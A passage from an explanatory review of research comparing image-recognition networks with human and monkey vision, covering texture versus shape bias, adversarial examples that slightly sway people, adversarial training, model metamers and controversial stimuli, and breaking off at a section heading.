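A good test would be to measure the small overlaps between features in Cammarata's retrained versions of InceptionV1, attack the networks, and compare the results with those for the original design. If the retrained networks have much less overlap but are just as easy to fool, interference is probably a minor cause of adversarial examples in networks of this kind.

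## The view that the comparison with people is unfair

Critics argue that networks and people could give different answers to the same image even if their underlying concepts were alike, because they receive the image and respond to it in different ways. A person sees it through an eye and can describe it in any words, while a network receives exact pixel values and has to choose from a fixed list. The other possible explanations, which are wrong cues, invisible patterns and interference, all place the difference inside the network.

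### What a system knows and what a test shows

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the psychologist Firestone (2020) applies Noam Chomsky's distinction in linguistics between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. A native speaker who mistakenly says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Similarly, infants know something about gravity, since they stare longer at an object that floats without support, but they still drop their toys because their hands are clumsy.

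The distinction can also help confirm that a difference is real. Chimpanzees may lack the right vocal tract for English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some signs but never the grammar, which suggests that chimpanzees lack more than the means to speak.

Firestone proposes three ways to make comparisons with networks fairer: give the network a human limitation such as blurred vision, give people a limitation of the network such as a short list of labels, or fit the task to each. The third made a difference in experiments on recognising objects from small pieces of photographs. Some researchers selected the pieces by testing people, who could recognise an object until the piece shrank below a critical size, when they suddenly failed. Networks' accuracy on the same pieces fell gradually, and the researchers concluded that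 human recognition works in a fundamentally different way. When another team selected pieces by testing a network, the network's accuracy fell as suddenly as people's had.

Some differences between people and networks remain even when the comparison is fair. Nine convolutional networks performed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes in a picture were the same, which is trivial for people. Poor human eyesight can't explain this difference, because people do better on the test, and people and networks had the same two answers to choose from. Firestone therefore thinks the difference is deep, at least for convolutional networks.

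Firestone treats texture bias as a matter of performance rather than competence. In this view, convolutional networks could classify by shape but did not need to, and they began to do so when Geirhos and colleagues trained them on Stylized-ImageNet. That result shows that a ResNet-50 can learn to classify by shape, but not that the ordinary ResNet-50 already had this ability, because the new training changed its weights. Evidence of a hidden competence has to come from the ordinary network itself.

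### Shape information inside the network

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, looked for shape information inside networks trained only on ordinary photographs. They ran AlexNet and ResNet-50 on the cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Without changing the networks' weights, they trained one simple classifier to predict the shape from the activity in the last convolutional layer, and another to predict the texture. Random guessing would be correct 6.25% of the time.

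| Network | Shape predicted from internal activity | Texture predicted from internal activity | Network's own answer matches the shape | Network's own answer matches the texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 77.9% | 65.6% | 19.3% | 32.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 66.2% | 80.9% | 16.3% | 41.1% |

AlexNet's internal activity predicted shape more accurately than texture, but its answers matched the texture more often. Shape became harder to predict in later layers, so the last steps of classification seem to discard some information about shape.

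This is the best evidence that the networks encode more information about shape than their classifications reflect. The evidence is limited, because the pixels also contain the shape and the classifier had to learn from labelled examples how to extract it. The network held the information in a form that a simple classifier could use, but it may never have treated that information as the shape of a cat.

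Hermann and colleagues then asked why the networks' answers follow texture. They trained networks from scratch on pictures of a large letter made of small copies of another letter, such as an H made of Ts. The networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, so their design does not stop them from learning shape. Replacing convolution with a form of self-attention also barely changed the shape bias (20.2% against 23.2%).

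The training images mattered more. Standard training crops each photograph at random, sometimes to only 8% of its area, which often cuts off part of the object's outline but leaves plenty of texture. Cropping around the centre instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%. In another series of tests, Hermann and colleagues distorted the colours of the training photographs, added blur and noise, used larger crops and trained for longer. Together these changes raised the shape bias to 62.2%, without any painted textures. They also lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.6% to 71.1%, but raised it on hand-drawn sketches from 22.4% to 30.5%.

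People see objects in dim light, in fog and at the edge of their vision, whereas most photographs in collections like ImageNet are well lit. Hermann and colleagues conclude that networks and people may differ mainly because of what they have seen. If so, the comparison is unfair in the same way as comparing two people's knowledge of birds when one has lived only in a city. Unequal experience would explain the gap in knowledge, but the gap would still exist.

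### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues object to the cue-conflict images. The texture in these images often contains colour and pieces of outline, such as parts of a chair, so an answer that matches the "texture" may come from local shape. The texture also fills the background, so it covers far more of the image than the shape does. The people in the original experiment answered by clicking on silhouette icons of the categories, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

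A more general objection is that when two cues conflict, a network's answer shows which one it follows, but the network might still rely heavily on the other in ordinary photographs. Burgert and colleagues therefore removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy fell.

The experiment used 50 ImageNet photographs for each of 16 everyday categories, mostly those that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently. Each photograph had five versions: the original, two shuffled (3 by 3 and 6 by 6), one with its texture smoothed and one in shades of grey. Twenty people took part, and each saw only one version of any photograph. The table shows what share of its accuracy on the original photographs each observer kept.

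| Observer | Global shape disrupted (3 by 3) | Local shape disrupted (6 by 6) | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet (convolutional) | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (newer convolutional) | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
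| ViT (vision transformer) | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP (transformer trained with text) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

A network that recognised objects only by texture should cope with the 6 by 6 grid, since every piece still has its texture. The ResNet-50 with basic training kept only 27.6% of its accuracy on the grid but about 80% when the texture was smoothed, so Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relies mainly on local shape. A better training recipe raised the same design's figure on the grid to 61.8%, though the EfficientNet result shows that the modern recipe doesn't solve the problem for every design. CLIP came closest to people overall.

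The 80% and the 28% are hard to compare, however, because the two operations differ in strength. On 800 images, Burgert and colleagues found that the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture and the 6 by 6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape, by their measures. ResNet-50 thus kept 80% of its accuracy with about half of the texture still there. Stronger blurring removes more texture but also damages the shape.

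Shuffling also creates straight seams that no photograph has. The pieces in a 6 by 6 grid are about 37 pixels wide, and BagNet does well on ImageNet using 33-pixel squares and ignoring their positions. Pieces of that size evidently contain enough information to recognise most objects, so some of ResNet-50's failures may come from the seams rather than the loss of shape. Modern training often masks or mixes parts of images, which could prepare a network for this kind of damage. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

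The same tests gave different results for other kinds of image. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s from scratch on five collections of medical images and five of satellite and aerial photographs. The medical networks differed most from the others in how they responded to the removal of colour, except with chest X-rays, which have no colour. For the satellite and aerial networks, smoothing the texture reduced performance on all five collections, and removing colour also reduced it. Shuffling reduced performance less in both fields than it did with everyday photographs.

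These results make sense because a stained tissue sample has diagnostic colours, and a field or a housing estate seen from above is largely a texture. A network that identified fields by their outlines would have the wrong concept of a field. Burgert and colleagues didn't test people on these images, so the results don't show whether a pathologist or a map-maker would depend on the same cues.

### Cue-conflict images with clearer cues

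Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, question how researchers calculate shape bias as well as the images they use. Suppose that one network names the shape in 8% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 2%, while another names the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%. Both have a shape bias of 80%:

8 / (8 + 2) = 80 / (80 + 20) = 0.8.

The first network can hardly recognise anything in these images, but the measure gives both networks the same score. Shape bias can also rise because a network has become worse at texture. In the experiments by Hermann and colleagues, the share of answers that matched the shape rose from 11.7% to 38.3%, while the share that matched the texture fell from 48.4% to 23.3%. If the texture share had stayed at 48.4%, shape bias would have reached only 44% instead of 62%.

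Restricting the answers also distorts the results. Suppose a network ranks "rabbit" first, "cat" second and "dog" third. If the test allows only "cat" and "dog", it records the network's answer as "cat". Convolutional networks named the shape in an average of 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 21% when they could use any ImageNet label. With the restricted list, the figures were 20% and 30%.

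Kim and colleagues also tested whether people can recognise the cues. Each of their 88 participants completed 100 tasks, half on shape and half on texture. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which, like error consistency, is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. For the cue-conflict images, kappa was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture.

People therefore often disagreed about what the texture was. Participants in the original experiment may have kept naming the shape, even when the researchers told them to name the texture, partly because they did not recognise the texture. The networks had an advantage because Geirhos and colleagues used only texture pictures that all four networks classified correctly.

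Kim and colleagues built their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, from ten categories that people know mainly by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten they know mainly by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. They collected 300 images of each and processed them to leave only the relevant cue. Agreement between people rose to 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture. Convolutional networks gave the right label, out of all the ImageNet labels, for 46% of the shape images and 63% of the texture images.

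The new measure gives partial credit. If the correct label is a network's second choice, the network scores 1/2, and if it is the hundredth, the network scores 1/100. The average over the shape images is the network's shape sensitivity, and the average over the texture images is its texture sensitivity. Texture preference is then

texture sensitivity / (shape sensitivity + texture sensitivity).

A standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.77 on the old images and 0.49 on the new ones, so the strong bias disappeared.

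The new test changed other results too. Storing a network's numbers with less precision made it less accurate on ordinary photographs but seemed to increase its shape bias on the cue-conflict images. On the new test, its sensitivity to both shape and texture fell, as one would expect if the network was getting worse overall. Twelve adversarially trained ResNet-50s also looked strongly shape-biased on the old images but showed no clear preference on the new ones. On the old test, the more accurate networks preferred texture among ResNet-50s trained in different ways, but preferred shape among different designs trained the same way. On the new test, shape preference was associated with higher accuracy in both comparisons.

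REFINED-BIAS compares how well a network recognises a clock by its shape with how well it recognises a strawberry by its texture. ResNet-50's score of 0.49 means that it recognises good examples of both cues about equally well, though a different choice of twenty categories might change the score. The test doesn't put the cues in conflict, so the score doesn't show how the network would classify a clock covered in strawberry skin.

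### What remains of texture bias

The critics haven't overturned the basic observation that an ordinary ResNet-50 classifies a cat with elephant skin as an elephant, while people call it a cat. They also haven't shown that the network relies on texture as little as people do. In the experiment by Burgert and colleagues, people lost 2% of their accuracy when the texture was smoothed, while the ResNet-50 with basic training lost 20% and even CLIP lost 5%.

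The claim that networks recognise ordinary objects mainly by texture has not held up so well. Networks trained on ImageNet contain a good deal of shape information, lose much of their accuracy when an object's parts are broken up, and recognise clear shapes about as readily as clear textures. They therefore differ from people in degree, and the size of the difference depends heavily on their training. It seems largest in the older networks on which the claim was first made.

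The exact shape-bias percentages are less reliable. A gap as large as the one between 22% and 96% probably reflects a real difference, even though the people could not always recognise the textures. But a difference of a few points between two networks may only reflect how often each failed to recognise either cue.

### Attacks that sway people

Firestone makes a similar argument about adversarial examples. A network receives every pixel value exactly, while a person looks at a screen with eyes that blur fine detail. Some adversarial changes are too small to alter a single value on an ordinary display. If a change never reaches a person's brain, we can't learn anything about their concepts from the fact that it doesn't fool them.

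Researchers had also mostly assumed, without testing them, that people were immune. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the word "anthropofabulation" for the habit of judging machines against an inflated idea of what people can do.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested the assumption in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They attacked ten networks at once, each with an added layer that blurs the image roughly as the eye does. They allowed perturbations of up to 32/255, four to eight times the usual limit and large enough to notice. Thirty-eight people saw each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of a high-contrast pattern, and then chose between two labels: cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage.

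For comparison, the researchers also showed images with the same change added upside down. The flipped change is just as noisy, but it changed fewer than 1.5% of the answers of two networks that were not used to make the attack. The upright version fooled those networks 57–89% of the time.

People made more errors with the upright version than with the inverted one. A later paper by several of the same researchers, which describes an experiment with the same design and group sizes, reports an increase of 4 to 9 percentage points. Of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 22 were less accurate with the upright version and 13 were not.

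In another condition, neither label was right. People might see an aeroplane that the researchers had altered to make the networks classify it as a dog, and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the label the researchers had targeted more than half the time, mainly when they answered quickly. This matters because a change that merely spoiled the image would not favour one wrong answer over the other.

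When people had unlimited time, they mostly recognised the original object. The brain's feedback connections may help them do this, or attacks on networks without feedback may not work on a brain that uses it.

Firestone points out that the attack added visibly dog-like features to the cats, and takes this to mean that much of the usual difference between people and networks comes from the eye. But blurring the networks' input didn't make them resist attacks as people do. A ResNet-101 trained with the blurring layer got none of the attacked images right. A model of the eye can help explain why some attacks fail on people, but not why they work so well on networks.

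Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, used smaller changes and no time limit. They showed people two copies of the same photograph side by side, each altered in a different way, and asked which looked more like a given class. The maximum size of the changes ranged from 2/255 to 16/255, and each of three experiments had nearly 400 participants.

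The most convincing version of the experiment used two altered copies of a photograph that showed neither of the two classes being tested. One copy might push networks towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". The researchers sometimes asked people which copy was more like a cat and sometimes which was more like a truck, so people couldn't do well by always choosing the sharper or noisier copy.

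Across all perturbation budgets, people chose the copy that the attack favoured about 55–57% of the time. At a budget of 2/255, they chose it 52% of the time, which is barely above guessing but too consistent across the group to be luck. A network that was not used to make the attack chose it 85.3% of the time. These last two rates are what we would expect if the attack determined 4 of every 100 answers for people and 71 for the network, and the rest were random guesses.

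Even this understates the difference. Neither class was in the photograph, so the people had no correct answer to give up. When participants were asked to classify single images, they made few errors, even with perturbations of 16/255. An attack can make a network replace a confident correct answer with a confident wrong one, whereas the same kind of attack slightly shifts a person's choice between two answers when the person has little other evidence.

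Though small, the effect matters for explaining adversarial examples. A person shares no weights with any network, so an attack that exploited only one network's quirks or overlapping features should not bias people towards any particular class. The results suggest that these attacks add features of the target class, as Ilyas and colleagues would expect, and that people are slightly sensitive to them. However, the researchers designed each attack to fool several networks at once, which favours patterns with some general meaning. An attack on a single network may contain fewer such patterns.

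In a further experiment at 16/255, people had to choose which of two images looked more like the target class, one made by attacking a transformer and the other by attacking a convolutional network. They chose the transformer's image about 60% of the time. The changes to that image followed the edges in the photograph more closely.

### Guessing the network's answer

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to guess how a network had classified strange images. In the first experiment, participants saw 48 of the patterned fooling images that Nguyen and colleagues made, each with AlexNet's label and a random label from another image. They picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time. Seven more experiments used other labels and other kinds of image, and in one the researchers asked only, "What is this?"

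Zhou and Firestone explain the result by distinguishing what something looks like from what it looks to be. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. AlexNet can't answer "looks like a crossword puzzle but isn't one", so it chooses the best label on its list, and people with the same restriction often choose the same one. On this account, AlexNet's answer reflects the lack of a better option more than its concept of a crossword puzzle.

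For most of the experiments, they reported the percentage of participants who agreed with the network more often than chance, which was usually between 80% and 90%. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that this makes the agreement look stronger than it was. With 48 labels to choose from, a participant who matched AlexNet on 2 of the 48 images counted as agreeing with it. By this method, about 45% of blindfolded participants would also count as agreeing. None of the 335 participants in the two experiments with 48 labels matched AlexNet on even half of the images.

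Dujmović and colleagues recalculated the results as the average share of images on which people and the network agreed.

| Images | Labels or images to choose from | Average agreement | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterned fooling images, with a random alternative | 2 | 74.2% | 50% |
| The same, with the network's second choice | 2 | 61.6% | 50% |
| The same, with all the labels | 48 | 10.1% | 2.1% |
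| Fooling images that look like static | 8 | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | 9 | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a small altered patch | 2 | 73.5% | 50% |
| Altered three-dimensional objects | 2 | 59.6% | 50% |

All of these were above chance, but much of the agreement came from a few images. One of them, labelled "chainlink fence", looks like a chain-link fence. For 21 of the 48 patterned images, agreement was at or below chance.

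Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were ruling out labels by colour or general form. They took ten of the images and offered alternatives that shared these properties. For example, the choices for an image with a glowing orange curve were "lighter", "missile", "table lamp" and "volcano". Agreement with AlexNet fell from 49.8% with random alternatives to 28.5%, where guessing would give 25%. AlexNet had assigned its label more than 99% confidence out of 1,000 possible labels.

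That last comparison is also a little unfair, because Nguyen and colleagues had optimised the images for AlexNet and not for people. They had altered each image thousands of times to raise the network's confidence in one label, so that label was bound to beat the alternatives.

The next tests avoid part of this problem. Dujmović and colleagues made new images that look like static by following the gradient of AlexNet or ResNet-18. People matched these images to their labels no better than chance, and agreement was not clearly above chance for any single image. The researchers also chose 20 images on which ten networks mostly gave the same confident answer. Pairs of networks agreed on the label more than 90% of the time, but a network and a person agreed only about 10% of the time when the alternative labels were similar.

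This counts against Zhou and Firestone's conjecture that people will tend to see a resemblance to the target class whenever an attack is visible and works on many accurate systems. Dujmović and colleagues also doubt that eyesight explains the difference. The same program made some images that people could interpret and others they couldn't, and some attacks change an object's colour or pose, which anyone can see.

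The lack of a "none of these" option can't explain every case either. CLIP has no fixed list of answers and could give a low score to any description, yet it scores the noise-like images that Salvatore and colleagues made for it higher than it typically scores real photographs. The researchers didn't ask people to match these images with descriptions, so people might find faint resemblances, but no person would call one of the images a better picture of a bedroom than a photograph of one.

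### When an attack changes the picture

Robust accuracy counts a network as wrong whenever its answer differs from the original label. This is unfair if the attack has changed the image so much that people would no longer give that label either. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found that attacks within the standard budget of 8/255 sometimes change images this much.

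Researchers attacked CIFAR-10 images to fool their best network, which still classified 74% of them correctly. They then had a small group of people label images that had fooled it. They estimate that people would score about 90% on the full set of attacked images, because the other 10% no longer fit their original labels. For example, people disagreed with the label "horse" for one image after the attack. If the network also got all of these images wrong, they would account for about 10 of the 26 percentage points between its score and a perfect one.

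A fairer target for a network on this test is therefore 90% rather than 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that robust accuracy would also level off near 90% as networks and training sets grow. Reaching that level with 2024 methods would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips available then.

The correction narrows the gap, but most of it remains. An ordinary network scores 0% on this test, so ambiguous images can explain little of its failure. The attacks that changed people's answers were unusual because Bartoldson and colleagues had made them against an adversarially trained network. To fool such a network within the same perturbation budget, an attack apparently often has to change something people can see.

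## Does resistance to attack bring human-like concepts?

If ordinary networks are easy to fool because their concepts differ from ours, a network that is hard to fool might have concepts closer to ours. Two papers from 2019 gave some reason to think so. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues found in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that the changes that fool adversarially trained networks tend to look meaningful to people, while those that fool ordinary networks look like static. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, adjusted an image's pixels until the network's internal features for it matched those for a photograph. When the network was adversarially trained, the resulting image resembled the photograph.

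Much of this early evidence consisted of pictures that looked convincing to the researchers. Later experiments tested the idea on larger groups of people and on neurons in monkeys' brains.

### Small changes that alter what people see

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, attacked four versions of ResNet-50, one ordinary and three adversarially trained. They showed people each altered photograph for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal. The perturbation budget limited the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, and most of the results use a budget of 30. Two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130 on the same measure.

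Image changes made with the ordinary network barely affected people. With the most effective adversarially trained network, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original animal. When the attack targeted a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected from guessing. Blending in a real photograph of the target animal, under the same limit on how much the image could change, had no such effect. The changes disrupted recognition about equally often at viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so the effect doesn't depend on a very brief glimpse.

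A budget of 30, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an image, changes each value by about 20 brightness steps, while most attacks on networks are limited to 4 or 8. So the attack probably added something crab-like to the picture of a dog, and people recognised it. The two kinds of network still differ, because following the gradient of an ordinary network does not lead to anything that people recognise.

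The nine labels also make the effect look stronger than it is, because people who must pick an animal will pick the nearest match, as Zhou and Firestone found with fooling images. When the attack started from pure noise, people chose the target 70% of the time, even though the images of some animals were often unconvincing.

Even the best network predicted human errors imperfectly, since people needed about twice as large a change as a second copy of the network to make errors at the same rate. Gaziv and colleagues got the strongest effects from a network adversarially trained with a budget of 3, and weaker ones from networks trained with budgets of 1 and 10, so a larger budget did not always help.

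### Steering neurons in the visual cortex

Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, compared networks with single recording sites in two macaque monkeys. The sites were in face-responsive parts of the inferotemporal cortex, a region that handles a late stage of object recognition.

The researchers recorded how each site responded to 800 photographs. They then fitted a formula that predicts the response as a weighted sum of a network's features, once with an ordinary ResNet-50 and once with an adversarially trained one. Both formulas predicted responses to new photographs about equally well. The researchers used each formula to alter ten photographs in steps that should gradually lower or raise the site's firing, and showed the altered photographs to the monkey the following day.

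In the first monkey, the average correlation between intended and actual firing was 0.86 for the adversarially trained network and 0.47 for the ordinary one. In the second monkey, the correlations were 0.71 and 0.31. The ordinary network's images emphasised local texture such as hair and fur, while the adversarially trained network's images emphasised the contours of whole faces. The researchers also made images for which the two networks predicted opposite responses, and only the adversarially trained network's predictions correlated positively with the neurons' responses.

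These figures come from only five sites in each monkey. Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, describes a larger experiment with five macaques and ten networks, in which adversarially trained ResNets and vision transformers again steered neurons as intended.

It may seem odd that two networks can predict a neuron equally well when only one can control it. Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, explain this by how little some features vary in photographs. Suppose that a neuron responds only to an outline feature, which has a standard deviation of 1 across photographs. A fine-detail feature has a standard deviation of only 0.01. If the fitted formula is

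outline + 3 × detail,

the unwanted second term typically adds an error of only 0.03, so the formula predicts the neuron almost perfectly. But the smallest change that raises the formula's prediction by a given amount goes mostly into the detail. A change of size 1 raises the outline by 0.32 and the detail by 0.95. The formula predicts that the neuron's response will rise by 0.32 + 3 × 0.95 ≈ 3.16, but it rises by only 0.32.

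In this example, the network's outline feature is fine and the fitted weights are at fault. Wang and colleagues report that some networks that failed to steer neurons could still predict which images from other networks would succeed. An ordinary network may therefore contain features much like those in the visual cortex, along with fragile ones that make attempts to control neurons with it fail.

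Models of the human brain have the same weakness. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard*, fitted networks to brain scans of people looking at photographs. With ordinary networks, changes to an image too small for people to notice could push the predicted response of a face region far outside its normal range. Adversarially trained networks gave steadier predictions, and the changes that did affect them looked meaningful and also affected other models. But the scans were made before the images were altered, so the experiment doesn't show how a person's brain would respond to the altered images.

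Biological neurons may not be especially stable. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) attacked the activity of neurons in primates' visual systems and found them about as sensitive to small, well-aimed changes to an image as adversarially trained networks are.

### Model metamers

A network's concept of a cat is too narrow if the network rejects pictures that any person would accept as a cat, such as a photograph of a cat with a faint adversarial change, and too broad if it accepts pictures that no person would. Adversarial training directly addresses the first fault, but only for images close to real photographs, and it is not guaranteed to fix the second.

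In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues tested for the second fault using model metamers, which are images built to produce nearly the same internal activity in a model as a given natural image. The term comes from research on human perception, where metamers are physically different stimuli, such as two mixtures of light, that look the same to people.

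To make a metamer, the researchers chose a stage of the network and recorded its activity for a photograph. They then started from random noise and adjusted it by gradient descent until it produced almost the same activity. Because these networks pass information only forwards, the later stages and the label then match too. People saw the metamer and chose one of 16 categories. If the network discards only differences that don't matter to people, people should be able to recognise the object in the metamer.

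People could recognise metamers from the early stages of ten ordinary networks, but they did little better than guessing with those from the last stages, many of which look like static. Networks trained without labels had the same problem. So did a ResNet-50 and an AlexNet trained on Stylized-ImageNet, the dataset that makes networks rely less on texture. The Stylized-ImageNet results suggest that texture bias is not the cause.

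Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognise in all five networks that the researchers first tested, whereas training with random noise of the same size did not. Forcing an ordinary network's metamers to be smooth helped less than adversarial training. People still recognised late-stage metamers from adversarially trained networks less well than natural photographs. The test also probably makes the networks look more human-like than they are, because people chose from only 16 categories and can sometimes guess correctly from a badly distorted image.

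Networks that resisted attacks better did not reliably produce more recognisable metamers. Resistance and recognisability had a correlation of 0.73 across 26 networks, but this came mostly from the gap between adversarially trained networks and the rest. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31, too weak to distinguish from chance. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that resisted attacks equally well. One smooths its internal activity before reducing the resolution, which prevents false patterns, and the other begins with filters modelled on the primary visual cortex. People recognised the first network's metamers much more easily.

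Networks were no better than people at recognising one another's metamers. Other networks mostly failed to recognise late-stage metamers from an ordinary ResNet-50, but did better on those from adversarially trained networks. Overall, other networks recognised the same metamers that people did. Much of the difference between a network and people therefore seems to be specific to that network, and adversarial training removes some of it.

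Perhaps each person also has metamers that nobody else would recognise. Researchers can't check, because making these metamers would require complete access to the person's brain activity. Feather and colleagues reply that a recognition system need not have this problem, because several changes to training and design reduced it in networks. This shows that the problem is avoidable, but people could still have it.

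Passing the test would not show that a network has human-like concepts either. A program that just copied every pixel would pass, because its only metamer for a photograph would be the photograph itself.

### Images on which robust networks disagree

Reznik and colleagues compared adversarially trained networks with people on controversial stimuli, images built to make two models confidently disagree. They used four networks with high robust accuracy, two convolutional (ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L) and two transformers (ViT-B and Swin-L).

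In earlier work on controversial stimuli, researchers changed pixels directly, and when both networks were robust, people often couldn't recognise anything in the result. Reznik and colleagues instead used BigGAN, a network that turns a list of numbers into a picture of an ImageNet category or a mixture of categories. For each image they picked two networks and gave each a different target, such as "lion" for the first and "race car" for the second. A search program then looked for the numbers that minimised

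−log p₁(lion) − log p₂(race car),

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities from the two networks. The total is 0.21 if both networks give their targets 90%, but 2.41 if one gives 90% and the other 10%, so the search favours images on which both are confident. In each round the program tried 22 lists of numbers and used the best ones to guide the next round, for up to 500 rounds.

The researchers used eight categories, four animals and four vehicles, which make 56 ordered pairs of targets. For each combination of a target pair and one of six pairs of networks, they ran the search at least eight times and kept the three images on which the less confident network was most confident. This gave 6 × 56 × 3 = 1,008 images.

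Sixty people each judged 168 of the images online, so each image received ten judgments. They chose between the two target labels, with no time limit, and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Each of the four networks with people, on images made to target that network | 48.6–51.3% |
| Each of the four networks with people, on images made to target the others | 64.6–72.0% |
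| 17 other adversarially trained networks with people | 60.7–73.2%, average 67.3% |
| The same 17 networks with one another | 67.2% |
| Pairs of people | 81.3% |
| One person with the majority of the other nine | 85.0–86.8% |

The design largely predetermines the top row's result, in which the networks appear no better than chance at predicting people's answers. On every image, one network favours "lion" and the other favours "race car". A person has to choose one of these labels, and so always agrees with exactly one of the two networks. The average over the four networks must therefore be 50%, however human-like they are.

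The design allows the four networks to score differently from one another. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one network's preferences, that network scored between 85.5% and 87.9% on the images made to target it, while the other three would have averaged about 38%. No network stood out in this way in the real experiment, so none of the four was much closer to people than the others.

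When people were certain of their answers, agreement was between 48.0% and 52.6%, and by the same arithmetic it had to average about 50%.

A measure that accounts for confidence is more informative, because two networks that always disagree can both score above zero if each is more confident on the images where people agree with it. On a scale from −1 to 1, ConvNeXt-L scored 0.15 and ResNet-101 scored 0.10, while neither transformer scored clearly above zero.

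The 17 other networks provide the best evidence, since they played no part in making or choosing the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, 14 percentage points less than people agreed with one another. Guessing would give 50%, so the networks' agreement with people was a little more than half as far above chance as people's agreement with one another. A network's agreement with people was not clearly related to its size, its accuracy on ordinary photographs or its robust accuracy.

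The 14-point gap may partly reflect how the researchers chose the images. Several of the 17 networks are similar in design to the four, so they may share some of the weaknesses that the search exploited. More importantly, Reznik and colleagues did not test any ordinary networks, so their results show that adversarially trained networks still differ from people, but not whether the training brought them closer. The researchers cite an earlier experiment with small images in which people tended to agree with an adversarially trained network when it disagreed with an ordinary one.

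Reznik and colleagues also point out that adversarial training only controls a network's answers within a small distance of real photographs. Farther away, the training doesn't determine where "lion" ends and "race car" begins. People mostly agree on that boundary, but it differs from network to network.

### How monkeys and networks rank ordinary pictures

The results so far come from altered or invented images. In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) used 3,200 less exotic pictures, which showed objects such as cars, planes and fruit against natural scenes. Other researchers had already recorded the responses of 100 neurons to these pictures in each of two macaques, in the inferotemporal cortex and an earlier visual area called V4.

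For any two categories, such as cars and planes, Qian and colleagues found the direction in a monkey's neural activity that best separates them. An image's position along this direction is its decision variable, which measures how car-like or plane-like the image is to that monkey. They did the same for each network, using the last layer before the output. Decision variable correlation is the correlation between two observers' decision variables for the same images, calculated within one category at a time. Two observers could both classify every car correctly and still have a correlation of zero, if how car-like each image was to one observer was unrelated to how car-like it was to the other.

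Noise in the recordings would make this correlation too low. To correct for it, the researchers split each observer's neurons or network units into two halves and calculated

correlation between observers / correlation between halves of the same observer.

If the first is 0.4 and the second is 0.8, for example, the corrected figure is 0.5.

| Observers | Decision variable correlation |
|---|---|
| The two monkeys | 0.57 |
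| 43 ordinary ImageNet networks with the monkeys | 0.29 |
| 9 adversarially trained networks with the monkeys | 0.27 |
| 13 networks trained on larger collections with the monkeys | 0.24 |
| Adversarially trained networks with one another | 0.69 |

Adversarial training made the networks much more like one another but no more like the monkeys. The fall from 0.29 to 0.27 is too small, compared with the differences between individual networks, to show that the training made them less monkey-like. The comparison is also limited because it used only two monkeys and 200 neurons. The monkeys simply watched the pictures, and the pictures may matter less to them than to people.

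This result seems compatible with the success of adversarially trained networks at steering neurons, because in that experiment, too, the ordinary network predicted responses to unaltered photographs about as well as the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training seems to change which alterations to a picture affect a network but do little to make it rank ordinary pictures as a monkey's brain does.

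It may also explain how the networks can correlate at 0.69 with one another on these pictures when the 17 networks in the experiment by Reznik and colleagues agreed only 67.2% of the time. Similar training can make networks respond alike to ordinary pictures without making them agree about a mixture of a lion and a car.

### Straighter paths through video

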